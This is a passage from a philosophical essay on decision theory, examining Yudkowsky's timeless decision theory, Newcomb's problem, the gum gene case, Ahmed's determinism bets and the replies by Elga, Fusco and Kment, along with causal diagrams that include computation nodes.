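The word "symmetry" suggests that the match holds in both directions: everything the decision determines also influences it, and everything that influences it is also something it determines. Yudkowsky encourages this reading when he introduces the idea as a symmetry between the facts that determine Gloria's decision and the facts that her decision-type determines. But his definition requires only the first half. If D is the set of things that an agent believes her choice determines, and I is the set of things that influence her choice through deliberation, the condition is

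D ⊆ I.

Every member of D must be in I, but I can have other members.

The condition can hold in only one direction, because no agent's decision could shape everything that shapes it. Gloria considers the $1,000 in box A, though her decision-type has no effect on that sum. She also relies on her utility function and her knowledge of how the predictor works, neither of which her choice determines. An agent who could use only facts that depended on her own choice could not work out what to choose.

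The name is therefore a little misleading, and it doesn't seem to have caught on. The article about Yudkowsky's theory in the online encyclopedia of LessWrong, a discussion site, doesn't use it. The article instead gives the central idea as a slogan: agents should decide as if they were determining the output of the abstract computation that they implement.

In the gum problem, it matters a great deal that the condition runs only one way. The gene influences the choice but does not depend on it, so it falls outside D, and the principle does not require a person to choose as though she could affect it. Her choice does determine whether she gets the saliva's protection, so she has to count that protection, which favours chewing. A two-way condition would also require the choice to influence the gene, which nobody believes it does.

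The principle requires an agent to count everything her choice determines, but it does not forbid her to count other things as well. An evidential agent who gives up gum may have considered the saliva and then decided that the bad news about her genes outweighed it. She has satisfied D ⊆ I, so the principle does not rule out abstaining, though it does not recommend it either. To rule it out, we must add that a fact outside D must not count as a difference between the options. The agent may still consider the gene when she estimates her overall risk, as long as she uses the same probability of having it whether she chews or not.

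Yudkowsky argues for this addition but does not put it into his definition. Suppose the abscesses are uncomfortable instead of fatal, and there is a new chance of getting one each day. An evidential agent without the gene avoids gum because she expects that if she chewed it, she would get abscesses as often as other chewers, most of whom have the gene. If someone persuaded her to chew gum for a few months, she would find that she got very few abscesses. Her prediction about chewing is false, but she never discovers this because she never tries it.

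### The answer to Nozick

Nozick asked one-boxers why they follow the dominance principle in the inheritance cases but not in Newcomb's problem. They can answer using determinative symmetry with the addition just described. Dominance reasoning compares the options while holding some state of the world fixed. This is harmless if the state does not depend on the agent's decision-type, because it leaves out nothing that belongs in her deliberation. The gum gene and the identity of the son's father are such states. The contents of box B do depend on her decision-type, so holding them fixed leaves out something that her type determines. Nozick concluded that dominance applies where the act does not influence the state. Yudkowsky's one-boxer can keep that rule but replace "act" with "decision-type".

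People might still answer the two problems differently because of the sums involved, or because a gene feels more fixed than a box. Yudkowsky devised Newcomb's Soda to remove these differences. Participants in a clinical trial drink one of two sodas, assigned pseudo-randomly so that half get each. The Chocolate Soda creates a strong but wholly unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the Vanilla Soda does the same for vanilla. Each participant then chooses one of the two ice creams. Those who drank the Chocolate Soda receive $1,000,000 when the study is over, whatever they ate. Those who eat vanilla receive $1,000. So far, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

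An evidential agent calculates that chocolate ice cream is worth $900,000 and vanilla $101,000, the same figures as for one box and both boxes with a 90% accurate predictor. But the participant's choice of ice cream doesn't affect which soda she drank. It determines only whether she gets the $1,000, so she should eat vanilla, as Gloria would. Unlike the gum problem, this one is decision-determined, because a random step replaces the gene. Participants of the vanilla-eating and chocolate-eating types both have an even chance of having drunk the Chocolate Soda, so their lotteries are worth $501,000 and $500,000 respectively.

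The example also counts against a later suggestion of Nozick's. According to Yudkowsky, Nozick proposed in 1993 that people weigh evidential and causal expected utility together. They would take one box because the evidential stakes in Newcomb's problem are so much larger than the causal ones. If w is the weight on the evidential figure, such a person takes one box when

799,000w > 1,000(1 − w),

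that is, when w is above 1/800. In Newcomb's Soda the differences are the same, $799,000 on the evidential side and $1,000 on the causal side, so anyone with a weight above 1/800 must eat chocolate. No fixed weighting leads to one box and vanilla.

Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and ate vanilla. The other three took one box and settled on vanilla, although one had first said chocolate. Two of the three thought their answers were consistent, and the third felt some inconsistency but kept to them. Four friends are very weak evidence about people in general, but their answers show that someone can choose one box and vanilla without having learned a theory that supports this combination.

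A defender of EDT can reject the question by denying that a careful agent would treat the two problems differently. The tickle defence leads in this direction. It holds that agents can break the correlation between states and acts by examining their own beliefs and desires. Critics have used models of rational deliberation in Newcomb's problem against this idea. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* argues that, on a proper understanding of rational deliberation, the idea works for some deliberative processes, though he describes the proposal as modest. Where it works, the evidential agent takes both boxes, so there is no difference between the two problems for a one-boxer to explain. This would not persuade Gloria, because she chooses by comparing the lotteries for each decision-type, and those stay the same however well she comes to know her own mind.

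Another rival shares more of Yudkowsky's approach. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment looks for an account that agrees with CDT on Newcomb cases and with EDT on some examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. He proposes that an option is as good as the outcomes it would probably have in possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact "causally unaffected by your decision". Like Yudkowsky, he lets some things vary with the choice and holds the rest fixed, and both hold the gum gene fixed. But Kment also holds the contents of box B fixed, because the decision at 8am has no causal effect on them, while Yudkowsky lets them vary because they depend on the player's decision-type.

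## In what sense a decision-type is a timeless fact

Yudkowsky's treatment of box B makes sense only if the predictor can respond to the player's decision-type at 7am and the player still settles that decision-type by deliberating at 8am. Whether this is possible depends on what kind of fact a decision-type is.

### Dispositions, outputs and truths about the future

A decision-type might be a disposition in the player's brain at 7am, the output of an abstract computation her brain carries out, or a tenseless truth about what she does at 8am.

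A disposition is a physical state, like the fragility of a glass. Her genes, her upbringing and a conversation at 6am could all have shaped it, but her deliberation at 8am cannot, because it comes later and is partly a product of the disposition. If a decision-type is only a disposition, the causal theorist is right to liken it to a gene. She might also choose differently from how she was disposed to choose. A phone call at 7:30 might change her mind, and a predictor that had examined only her brain would then be wrong.

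A computation is a procedure with exact steps, and the same computation can run in many places, as long division can run on paper or in a calculator. Yudkowsky points out that an agent's beliefs about a problem and her algorithm for deciding, once specified, fix the output. Given Newcomb's problem, the causal algorithm always outputs the decision to take both boxes. Genes and upbringing affect which computation the agent's brain carries out, but not what that computation outputs. Her deliberation is more closely connected to the output, because to deliberate is to go through the steps that lead to it.

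The player's answer comes only from the weighing of beliefs and desires that makes up the computation. If she identifies herself with that weighing, her choice determines the output wherever the computation runs. She has less reason to think so if she identifies herself with the particular brain that carries it out at 8am. As a physical object, that brain seems to discover the output rather than determine it, just as a calculator displays the answer to 7 × 8, which would be 56 even if nobody had ever built a calculator.

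A tenseless truth about the player, such as "she takes only box B at 8am on 3 May", is true whenever anyone says it. She settles it in the ordinary way, because her deliberation causes the act that makes it true. But such a truth can hold even if nothing beforehand settled the event. The philosopher John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, gives the example of a radium atom that decayed in 1940. In ordinary English, it was already a fact in 1939 that the atom would decay the next year, but it does not follow that anything in 1939 had settled the matter. A predictor at 7am cannot consult such a truth directly, so it needs something that exists at 7am.

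| Decision-type as | What settles it | Can deliberation at 8am settle it? | How a predictor could learn it at 7am |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Causes before 7am | No | By examining the brain |
| Output of a computation | The steps of the computation | Yes, if the agent is the computation | By running or analysing the same computation |
| Tenseless truth | The act at 8am | Yes, by causing the act | Only through other evidence |

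Yudkowsky defines a decision-type as the sort of choice an agent makes, whether or not she has made it yet, which sounds most like a tenseless truth. His argument also depends on the output of a computation, which connects the predictor's forecast with the player's deliberation, and the computation has its own node in his diagrams. If the predictor analyses the computation correctly and nothing disturbs the player before 8am, her disposition, the output and the tenseless truth all correspond to the same choice, and differ only in whether she can regard them as up to her.

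### Change and determination

A natural objection is that nothing influences a timeless fact. Influencing something seems to mean making it different from how it was, and a fact without a date was never any different. A common argument for taking both boxes has the same form: the player cannot change what is in box B, so she should ignore it.

But dependence does not require change. The area of a square depends on the length of its side, even if no square ever grows. Yudkowsky argues that nobody changes the future either.

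People get their idea of change from observing one thing at two times. An egg is whole at 7am and broken at 8am. These are two facts, the egg's state at 7am and its state at 8am, and neither fact changes. Tomorrow could change in this sense only if it went one way and later went another. That would require a second kind of time in which the whole of history could change, and Yudkowsky denies that this exists. Tomorrow will have one outcome, just as yesterday did.

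People can change what he calls a future-in-isolation, the future that a part of the world would have if nothing outside it interfered. Suppose a lecturer sees that she will not get tenure if things go on as they are. She starts to publish more, and a year later the forecast for her career is better. The two forecasts differ because they start from different times. Her actual future did not change, because it always included the extra work. The notion applies only to parts of the world, because nothing exists outside the whole world to interfere with it.

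None of this makes decisions pointless, because if our future is already determined, people's decisions are among the things that determine it. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an imagined world in which an alien author writes a novel and then stages it with living people, using hidden machinery to push events back on course whenever somebody departs from the plot. The outcome there would be the same whatever anyone decided, but as far as anyone knows, our world has no such machinery.

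He finds a similar mistake in the fear that physics leaves no room for choice. If the physical state of the world settles a decision, then

p(decision | physics) = p(decision | physics, agent),

so the agent seems to contribute nothing. But this treats the agent as something outside physics. A complete physical description already includes her brain and its deliberation. Mentioning her separately adds nothing, just as the laws of aerodynamics add nothing to a complete description of every atom in an aeroplane and the air around it. Nobody concludes from this that wings have no effect on flight.

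Yudkowsky therefore wants decision theorists to say that decisions determine outcomes rather than change them, whether or not the decisions are themselves determined. This refutes one argument for taking both boxes. If "I cannot change it" were a good reason to ignore the contents of box B, it would be an equally good reason to ignore everything that will happen tomorrow.

But a causal theorist can restate her argument without the word "change": the player's act will cause some of what happens tomorrow, but it causes nothing about the box. Yudkowsky also keeps the language of causation, so he needs a separate reason to think that decisions determine things they do not cause. One could also question how objective this causal contrast is. Price (2011) starts from Newcomb problems and argues for a modest subjectivism about causation, modelled on David Lewis's suspicion that only a subjectivist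 can understand objective chance. If causal beliefs have such a subjective element, it is harder to use them as an independent standard for what a choice can influence.

### A number that is already prime

Martin Gardner devised a version of Newcomb's problem that makes it plain that the player cannot change what is in the box. Box B is transparent, and she can see a large whole number written on a piece of paper inside. If the number is prime, she will receive $1,000,000. The predictor chose a prime number if and only if it expected her to take only box B. She has no calculator and cannot tell whether the number is prime. Gardner remarks that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime one.

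Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change her own decision either, because the player's deliberation, like a test for primes, is a computation with a fixed output. He thinks this sounds odd only because someone who is deciding feels that several futures are open to her.

The dependence is easier to see with smaller numbers. Suppose the predictor chose between 10,007, which is prime, and 10,001, which is 73 × 137. Both facts hold whatever anyone decides. Before the player looks, only the choice of number on the paper depends on her decision-type, just as the contents of an opaque box would. The problem becomes harder once she has looked. If she sees 10,001, she knows exactly what is in the box, and the only thing left in doubt is whether the number is prime. Assuming the predictor is never wrong, she has to imagine that 10,001 is prime when she imagines taking one box, and that it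 is composite when she imagines taking both.

One of these two suppositions contradicts arithmetic, but she can reason with both because she does not know which. With pencil and paper she could find out, but then she would know whether the million was hers before deciding whether to leave $1,000 behind, which is a different problem. Gardner avoids it by giving her no means of testing the number.

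### Why deliberation involves impossible worlds

If every decision is the output of a fixed computation, then all deliberation resembles Gardner's problem. When a player who will take one box considers taking both, she imagines a computation having an output that it logically cannot have. The same is true when she considers any other option she will not choose. Yudkowsky calls this "the confusing singularity at the heart of decision theory".

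Deliberation still works because she does not know which options are impossible until she has decided. She may guess her choice confidently, but she does not know it as long as she admits some chance that further thought will change her mind. She compares the worlds she has imagined, chooses the best, and so learns that it was the only possible one. Similarly, a chess program's code and the position on the board fix its next move, but the program finds that move by evaluating others that it will not make.

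Causal agents also imagine impossible worlds, but Yudkowsky argues that theirs are knowably impossible. If the predictor is never wrong, a causal agent can work out that nobody takes only box B and finds it empty. Yet if she expects to take both boxes, she calculates what she would get by taking only box B on the assumption that it would almost certainly be empty.

No observation can settle the dispute directly, because the theories disagree about the results of choices that agents do not make. Yudkowsky imagines each side proposing an experiment. A timeless decision theorist tells the causal agent to take only box B once, out of curiosity, and see whether it is empty. The causal agent replies that in a proper test, an outside force unknown to the predictor would press the button for her. She would then receive only box B and find it empty, as she predicted.

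Each experiment assumes its designer's view of what it means to choose differently. The predictor foresees an act of curiosity but not the outside force. Yudkowsky prefers the curiosity test because a timeless agent can carry it out without changing her predictions, whereas a causal agent would have to start expecting a full box for that one occasion. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to test a theory's predictions through ordinary choices, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that only an outside intervention reveals what an act would bring about.

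Determinism creates a related difficulty for causal decision theory, even without appeal to computations. One version of the theory rates an act by its expected value given everything causally upstream of the choice. Pruss (2010), in *causal decision theory and determinism*, points out that in a deterministic world these upstream facts rule out every act but one. The expected value of any other act is then undefined, because it would be conditional on something impossible.

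A theory that uses impossible worlds must also specify what else is true in them. Logic alone cannot do this, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. The theory therefore needs a rule about which facts vary with the choice. Yudkowsky's rule lets other instances of the same computation vary. Two thought experiments about duplicates support this part of his view without relying on his theory.

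### Doubles and copies

In 1991, Leslie imagined crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a mirror. He pushes against it and feels flesh instead of glass. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and he is touching his double, who does whatever he does with left and right reversed. If Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills a bird too. Leslie does not cause this second death, since his double throws the other stone, but he can make certain that it happens by throwing his own stone.

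He calls this quasi-causation. He thinks it is more than evidence, because if he threw a stone, his double really would throw one. Unlike causation, it works in both directions, so the double also quasi-causes Leslie's throw. It can also work backward in time. Leslie supposes that Newcomb's predictor runs a computer model of him that develops faster than he does. If he took both boxes, he would quasi-cause the model to have already taken both, and the model's choice would have caused the predictor to leave box B empty. He therefore takes only box B. He would do the same with a predictor that was right 60% of the time, although Nozick presumed that everyone would then take both.

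A causal theorist can accept every detail of this story and still deny that Leslie has any control over his double. They disagree about what would have happened if Leslie had not thrown. Leslie thinks his double would not have thrown either. The causal theorist holds fixed everything that Leslie's throw does not cause, and so concludes that the other stone would have flown anyway. David Lewis reasoned this way. Although he had compared predictors with replicas, he would still take the extra thousand however reliable the predictor was, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million.

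Leslie replies that dominance reasoning can seem just as persuasive where it is plainly mistaken. Suppose that an actor watches a player and almost always copies her choice. A payoff table may still show that one option is better for her whatever the actor does, but she would be foolish to choose it if that will cause him to choose it too. The example shows that a payoff table is not enough to justify dominance reasoning, but not that quasi-causation matters as much as causation, since a causal theorist also rejects dominance reasoning in this case.

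The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a version without a mirror universe, which uses a deterministic program whose goal is to get money for itself. Someone copies the program, places the two copies far apart and gives them exactly the same inputs. Each copy can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Whatever the other copy does, a copy gets $1,000 more by taking the money, so a causal agent takes it. But unless something malfunctions, both copies do the same thing, so either both send the money and each gets $1,000,000, or both take it and each gets $1,000.

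A causal agent in this position who is 99% confident that its copy will take the money values sending at $10,000 and taking at $11,000. But it should expect to receive a million dollars if it sends and a thousand if it takes, since those outcomes always accompany those choices. Carlsmith also gives each copy a whiteboard. Whatever one copy writes on its board also appears on the other's, even if they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. The copies could not make the boards differ even if someone offered them ten million dollars to do it.

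The example has no predictor, so it avoids the complaint that a predictor is bribing people to be irrational. It also extends to the past. Suppose the copying takes place on Monday and the choice on Friday. Someone could keep an untouched record of Monday's program, run it later with Friday's inputs, and get Friday's choice. What this record would produce was already a fact on Monday. Carlsmith thinks that the program nevertheless decides on Friday what that fact has always been. This kind of control determines a fact about the past without changing it, and a causal theorist will say that it isn't the kind that matters for choice.

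### Bets on a determined past

Most people have no exact copies, but if determinism is true, everyone's choices are related to the past as Friday's choice is to Monday's program. Arif Ahmed has designed bets that depend on this relation. In Kment's version of one of them, an agent either raises her arm or keeps it down, and her payoff depends on whether a proposition P is true. P is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, combined with the actual laws of nature, makes it necessary that she keeps her arm down.

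| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The agent is certain that determinism is true and that she has no causal influence on the past or the laws. If she raises her arm, P must be false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P must be true and she wins $1. The two $10 outcomes cannot occur. Ahmed concludes that she should keep her arm down, and Kment agrees.

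Standard causal decision theory gives the opposite answer. P concerns the past and the actual laws, so it has the same probability, p, whichever act she considers. Raising her arm is worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. Raising it is worth $9 more whatever p is, even though she knows she will lose the bet if she raises it. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues for its title claim from a choice between two such bets.

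According to *Decision-making under determinism*, the trouble arises because nobody can hold both the past and the laws fixed while varying the choice. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, traces it to the standard theory of counterfactuals. If the laws are deterministic, that theory implies that any difference in the present would require either a violation of the laws or a different distant past. Causal theorists have usually held the past fixed and allowed a small violation of the laws just before the act.

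The philosopher Cian Dorr's account of counterfactuals keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that causal decision theory gives Ahmed's preferred answers if it uses these counterfactuals. But Kment constructs a variant that defeats this solution by replacing P with the claim that the laws lead from yesterday's state, as it actually was, to a lowered arm. Dorr's account keeps the laws the same whichever act the agent considers, so the new claim has the same probability for both acts, and causal decision theory again recommends that she raise her arm.

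Other causal theorists try to hold both the past and the laws fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, outlines an account on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests adding impossible worlds to the standard semantics, which brings causal theorists close to Yudkowsky's description of deliberation. But according to Kment, adding impossible worlds does not by itself give the right answer to the arm bet.

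### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) presents the difficulty as two questions. Suppose someone cares only about speaking the truth and is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true. Is she rationally required to say so when asked? And is she required to take two boxes in a problem where taking two causally dominates taking one? Causal theorists have good reason to answer yes to both, but Elga proves that they cannot do so within any suppositional decision theory, which rates each option using probabilities on the supposition that the agent takes it. The usual forms of causal and evidential decision theory are both suppositional.

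Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates the proof using two problems about raising a hand. Let D be the deterministic theory, and let H state that the universe began in a way that, according to D, leads to a raised hand. In the truth problem, raising the hand wins a prize k if D is true, and keeping it down wins k if D is false. In the money problem, the agent receives a large sum m if H is true, whatever she does, and an extra small sum t if she keeps her hand down. The letters in this table stand for the probabilities on each supposition:

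| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros represent combinations that the definition of H rules out. In the truth problem, raising the hand is better only if a is greater than d + f. In the money problem, raising it is worth m(a + b) and keeping it down is worth md + t. Keeping it down must be better however small t is, so a + b cannot be greater than d. So a must be greater than d in the truth problem but no greater than d in the money problem.

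The table also shows that an agent who is confident of D cannot hold the probabilities of both D and H fixed across the two acts. Suppose she holds the laws fixed, so that D has a probability of 90% whichever act she considers. Then a and e are both 0.9, and H, a proposition about the beginning of the universe, is at least 90% likely if she raises her hand and at most 10% likely if she does not. If she holds H fixed instead, the probabilities of D in the two rows add up to at most 1, so she cannot be confident of D in both. Elga does not say which of the two should vary. He concludes that causal theorists must answer no to one of his questions or abandon suppositional decision theory.

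Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. The proof uses the same probabilities in both problems, but Fusco argues that an agent's probabilities can shift during deliberation. In one of her examples, an excellent predictor has left money for a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey. It left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to travel there. If she begins 75% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But as she sets out for Secaucus, she becomes more confident that she is going, and therefore that the predictor foresaw it. Once she is more than 40% confident of going, Secaucus has the higher causal expected value. Fusco's version of causal decision theory permits her to go.

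Similarly, someone who faces the truth problem may become confident that she will raise her hand and that the laws predicted this. Someone with the same initial beliefs who faces the money problem may become confident of the opposite. By the time they act, their probabilities differ, so the proof does not apply to them. If one person faced both problems at once, she would add up the payoffs, and keeping her hand down would dominate only if t were greater than k.

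Fusco lets the agent's confidence about the past vary, but does not let the past itself depend on the choice. She takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. Her reply works in the truth problem because a shift in the agent's confidence can change which act is better. The reply therefore does not seem to help with the arm bet. If the agent treats P as independent of her act, raising her arm is better by $9 at every level of confidence.

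James Joyce defends the causal answer to a version of that bet. He argues that if determinism is true, one of the agent's options is impossible, so she faces no real decision. She should therefore consider only the case where determinism is false. Kment replies with another example, in which an agent is nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism pays her $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses her $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the case she thinks likely and bet against determinism, because that bet pays $1 more if determinism is false.

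### Kment's proposal and determinative symmetry

The causally unaffected facts that Kment holds fixed include the past and the laws. The agent evaluates each act on the assumption that these facts permit it. When she considers raising her arm, she assumes that yesterday's state and the laws allow it, which under determinism means that P is false. When she considers keeping it down, she assumes that P is true. Raising her arm is therefore worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1, so she keeps it down. No past fact depends on her choice, but her assumption about the past differs between the two options.

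In Newcomb's problem, Kment's rule therefore does not always recommend taking both boxes, even though he holds the contents of box B fixed. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate. If the player is certain that the unaffected facts settle her choice, the rule gives the evidential expected values, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. If she is certain that they do not settle it, and thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty, the rule gives the causal expected values, $500,000 and $501,000. If she is unsure, it gives a weighted average of the evidential and causal values.

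Taking one box is better if the evidential figures have a weight above 1/980. Let δ be the player's probability that the unaffected facts settle her choice, and suppose that if they do, she is equally likely to take one box or both. Under Kment's rule, the evidential figures then have a weight of δ/(2 − δ), so δ only needs to be above about 0.2%. Few people are sure enough that determinism is false to put δ lower than that, so for most players, a rule that holds the contents of the box fixed would recommend taking one box.

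Kment considers the objection that his rule involves an implausible jump. If the player is certain that the unaffected facts give one of her options a chance of 99.99% but do not settle her choice, taking one box is worth $500,000. If she becomes certain that they do settle it, the value rises to $990,000. He replies that the relevant belief jumps at the same point. Her probability that the box is full, on the assumption that the facts permit her to take one box, goes from 50% to 99%. This explains the jump in value, but someone who finds it odd that such a small difference matters so much may find the jump in her beliefs odd too.

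Yudkowsky wrote his manuscript before Ahmed published these bets, so we have to infer what determinative symmetry implies about them. The arm bet appears to be decision-determined, since everyone who keeps her arm down wins $1 and everyone who raises it loses $1. Gloria would keep hers down. She need not think that her choice alters yesterday's state. That state is like the number on Gardner's piece of paper, and P is like the claim that the number is prime. The state already exists, and whether the laws lead from it to a lowered arm is a fixed result that she has not yet worked out. That result, not the state, depends on her choice.

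By the same inference, Gloria would raise her hand in Elga's money problem if m were much larger than t and she were confident enough of D. She would answer no to his question about two boxes, so his proof creates no dilemma for her. Her answer to Newcomb's problem also wouldn't change suddenly when she became certain of determinism, because it depends on how much likelier the box is to be full for one type of player than for the other, whatever explains the predictor's accuracy.

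Determinism might seem to undermine her answer to the gum problem. If the state of the world yesterday settles whether someone chews gum, and her genes are part of that state, perhaps her genes depend on her choice too. Ahmed describes agents as choosing between whole worlds that differ in the unknown causes of a choice as well as in its effects. Leslie extends quasi-causation only to similar behaviour, not to the shared causes behind it. On his view, if a gene causes both smoking and a disease, someone who smokes may quasi-cause her identical twin to smoke, but she does not quasi-cause the twin to have the gene or develop the disease.

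The comparison with Gardner's number gives the same result. Yesterday's state, including the gene, corresponds to what is on the paper. The agent holds it fixed while she imagines chewing and abstaining, and varies only what it leads to. One of the two worlds she imagines is impossible, as in any deliberation. She uses the same probability of having the gene for both options, so she chews the gum.

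## How diagrams represent a decision-type

When an agent imagines choosing differently, she needs a rule for which facts to hold fixed and which to vary. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) provides one by adding a node to the causal diagrams that causal decision theorists use. The node represents the output of the computation by which the agent decides. An agent who follows TDT works out what would happen for each possible value of this node and makes the choice with the best result.

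### Why a computation needs a node

Yudkowsky first argues for such nodes with a case that involves no decision. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both, transistor by transistor, and knows that they work, but she has not done the multiplication herself. A reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She therefore gives each number a 50% chance of appearing on any given screen, but is sure the two screens will match.

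An ordinary causal diagram cannot represent all of this. It would have arrows from the factory that built the calculators to each calculator's state, and from each state to a screen. The screens could then be correlated only through the calculators' states. The observer already knows those states completely, so seeing one screen should not change what she expects on the other. The screens would be independent in this diagram, like two coin tosses, and each combination of numbers would have a 25% chance. A bet that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would then be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody would pay ten cents for it.

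Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product of 678 and 987, with an arrow to each screen. The observer cannot see this node directly, but she can learn its value from either screen or from a third calculator. The node represents her uncertainty about arithmetic, which behaves in the diagram much like uncertainty about a cause. Someone who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need the node. Yudkowsky does not claim that computations exist in a realm of numbers, and he warns against reading the arrows as physical influence from one.

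Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky replies with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you die if the product is 669,186. In the second, you die unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which gives you a 15 in 16 chance of dying. A sensible person who had not calculated the product would take the first gamble. Enough choices like this would show that she treats the product as though it had a probability of about 50%.

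### Newcomb's problem with the extra node

A diagram needs a node of this kind if the computation behind a decision runs in more than one place. In Yudkowsky's example, Andy's mind runs on a computer. Just after 7am, the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings and runs the copy until it has chosen. The predictor fills box B if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8am, after hearing the same recorded instructions as the copy.

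| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Andy's state at 7am | The copy's choice and Andy's choice | Both start from the same physical state |
| The output of Andy's computation | The copy's choice and Andy's choice | Both carry out the same computation |
| The copy's choice | The contents of box B | The predictor acts on what the copy does |
| The contents of box B and Andy's choice | Andy's winnings | Together they settle what he receives |

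An observer who thinks Andy is 60% likely to take only box B should also think the box is 60% likely to be full. Yudkowsky argues that Andy should use the same diagram to think about himself. TDT then works as follows:

1. Set the computation's output to "only box B". The copy takes only box B, so the box is full. Andy also takes only box B and gets $1,000,000.
2. Set the output to "both boxes". The copy takes both, so box B is empty. Andy takes both and gets $1,000.
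3. Choose the output that leads to more money, which is "only box B".

The node represents the output of the computation that makes this comparison, so Andy and the copy reach the same result. No arrows lead into the node, so intervening on it removes no arrows. Setting its value therefore gives the same probabilities as learning it, which is why TDT agrees with EDT here.

CDT intervenes on Andy's choice at 8am instead. This cuts the arrows into his choice from the computation and from his state at 7am, and leaves the copy's choice unchanged. To evaluate at least one of his options, Andy then has to imagine a world where he and his copy choose differently, although they run the same computation. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 is one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

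Yudkowsky adds that causal theorists do not think this way about other people. Bob, a causal theorist, has watched the predictor succeed a thousand times. When he sees another player take only box B, he correctly infers that the box is full. But when his own turn comes, he treats his choice as unconnected to what is in the box. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

Bob could answer that he is forecasting when he watches others and choosing when he plays, and that these tasks call for different calculations. Yudkowsky allows for this answer, since he stresses that his diagram only assigns probabilities and that someone can accept it without accepting his rule for choosing. Bob could add the extra node, agree with every forecast, and still intervene on his own act. The diagram therefore shows that they disagree about which node to intervene on, but Yudkowsky needs other arguments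 to show that Bob picks the wrong one.

### A predictor that makes mistakes

The predictor can take shortcuts instead of running an exact copy of Andy's computation. It might ignore the colour of his walls, for example, much as the young Gauss, in a well-known story, summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the predictor can prove that its shortcut always gives Andy's answer, Yudkowsky uses a single node for both computations.

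If the predictor is reliable but imperfect, he gives the prediction its own node and draws an arrow to it from the output of Andy's computation. Each output then leads to each prediction with some probability. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the two outputs lead to the same lotteries that Gloria compares.

Yudkowsky has two main reasons for pointing the arrow this way. First, whether the predictor's approximation goes wrong is a fact about the world that someone could discover. Second, changing Andy's computation would change the predictor's forecast, but changing the forecast would not change Andy. He still calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". Such diagrams suit physical mechanisms, but he is using one to represent uncertainty about related mathematical facts, for which it isn't obviously suited. He says he would abandon the solution if it led an agent to imagine worlds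 she could tell were inconsistent.

If the arrow instead ran from the forecast to the computation, an intervention on the computation would cut it. The box would then be equally likely to be full whichever output the computation gave, so Andy would take both boxes. TDT's answer for an imperfect predictor therefore depends on a direction that Yudkowsky chose partly for convenience, although his second reason is a natural one.

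### The gene selects a computation

The gum problem also needs the extra node, even though it has no predictor and no copies. Yudkowsky asks how the correlation between chewing gum and having the gene could arise. If everyone who had read the research reasoned causally, they would all chew gum, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. He therefore imagines a population in which people without the gene instinctively follow EDT and avoid gum, while people with the gene decide by a different computation, X, and chew it.

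His diagram has a node for the output of each computation, with an arrow from each to the person's choice. The gene also has an arrow to the choice, because it determines which of the two outputs matters. A carrier's choice depends only on X, and a non-carrier's depends only on the evidential computation, E. The gene has another arrow to throat abscesses, but none to E or X. It selects which computation a person's brain carries out, and has no effect on what that computation outputs. (Yudkowsky writes that chewing and abscesses are independent given the gene. His own table rules this out, since chewing lowers a carrier's risk of death from 99% to 89%, so the diagram also needs an arrow from chewing to abscesses.)

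Suppose that Louie is deciding by X but does not know whether he has the gene, and gives it a probability of g. He considers each output that X could have:

- If X outputs "chew", carriers chew gum and have an 89% risk. Non-carriers still avoid gum and have an 11% risk. Louie's overall risk is 0.89g + 0.11(1 − g).
- If X outputs "avoid", carriers have a 99% risk and nothing changes for non-carriers. His overall risk is 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g).

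Chewing lowers his risk by 10g percentage points. If g is one half, the risk is 50% with gum and 55% without it. The probability of the gene is the same in both calculations, so avoiding gum is not evidence that he lacks the gene.

Yudkowsky argues that the evidential agent makes the same mistake here as the causal agent does with the boxes. A carrier who thinks "if I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" is imagining that X has one output in her and another in every other carrier. If X's output were to avoid gum, all carriers would avoid it, and avoiding gum would no longer suggest that someone lacked the gene.

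### Functional decision theory

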